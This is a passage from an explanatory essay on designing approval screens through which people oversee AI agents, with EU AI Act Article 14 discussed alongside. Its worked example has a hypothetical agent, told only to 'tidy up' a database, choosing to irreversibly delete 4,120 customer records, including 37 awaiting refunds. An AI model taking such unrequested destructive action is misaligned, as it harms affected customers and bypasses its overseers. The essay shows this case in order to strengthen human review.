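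Abstraction can also protect reviewers, such as content moderators who look at violent and abusive images all day. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) altered the images moderators saw during their normal work. Showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact, but moderators had difficulty working with fully blurred ones. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) let online workers uncover parts of a blurred image when they needed to. This reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate.

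These results favour hiding detail at first but letting people reveal it, because moderators sometimes need it to decide. A customer's photograph can be left out altogether, since it has no bearing on whether the company owes her a refund and could bias the reviewer towards her.

### The deletion as an approval screen

The table redraws the request to delete inactive customers, using the parts of these designs that seem most useful. Nobody has tested the combination.

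| Part of the screen | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Instruction | You asked: "Tidy up the customer database." |
| Effect | The agent wants to delete the records of 4,120 of your 96,000 customers. 37 of them are waiting for refunds, and the company will lose the details it needs to pay them. |
| Undo | Impossible once deleted. The system can save a copy first and keep it for 30 days. |
| Evidence | Trial run on a copy of the database, 14:02: 4,120 records deleted (log entry 18). Comparison with open refunds: 37 matches (log entry 19). |
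| Not checked | Tax records, legal disputes |
| Choices | Delete 4,083 and keep the 37 / Delete all 4,120 / Delete nothing / Show the 37 customers |
| Command (opens on request) | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-12-01';` |

The screen shows the user's instruction verbatim, so the approver can see that nobody asked for a deletion. The agent chose to delete the records when it could have archived them. A paraphrase such as "You asked to remove inactive customers" would hide that choice.

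The description of the effect uses the word "delete" and gives counts instead of percentages. It combines facts from separate log entries, like the cumulative-consequence display that Hossain and colleagues tested. It also includes what the 37 customers could lose.

The undo line shows the reviewer how serious a mistake would be. Saving a copy would make the deletion much less risky if she can restore the records herself and has a reason to look at them within 30 days. But the company would then be storing personal data for another month, which it may have promised not to do.

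The reviewer can open the source of each number, and the numbers come from the database rather than from the agent's account of its work. The screen also lists what was not checked, because people can easily assume that if no problem is mentioned, there is none. The list can include only gaps that somebody thought of, so it should not carry a green tick or any other sign that the rest is safe.

The choices let the reviewer protect the 37 without refusing the other 4,083 deletions. No option is selected in advance, because a default would act as a recommendation. The names of the 37 stay hidden until she asks for them, which keeps the screen short and avoids showing personal data to everyone who handles the request.

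The screen shows the command so that a database administrator can check the date. Approval applies only to that command and to the records counted in the trial run. If a customer logs in before the deletion starts, the software should leave that customer's record out or ask again. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for an agent that runs laboratory experiments. The approval card shows the aim, the method, the samples the agent may use and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. After approval, the software checks every step against those limits without asking again.

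The reviewer can read the whole screen in about half a minute. That is reasonable for deleting 4,120 records but far too long for each of the hundreds of small actions an agent takes in a day.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that tidies a customer database would probably not count as one. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

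- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt if the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

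These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The wording of Article 14 did not change.

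The article sets almost no requirements for the display. It doesn't specify whether a reviewer must see an action's consequences or the people it affects, whether a summary must link to evidence, how many decisions one person may handle, or how many harmful actions reviewers may miss. It requires suppliers to enable awareness of automation bias, which is easier than reducing it. A notice warning people not to rely too much on the system might satisfy that clause, even if the prompt below it read "Tidy up inactive customer records". Such a screen could still fail the general requirement that oversight be effective.

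*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The organisation that uses a system often decides how many requests each reviewer gets and how long they have for each. Even if a supplier delivered the redrawn deletion screen, a customer could still give its staff five seconds to read it.
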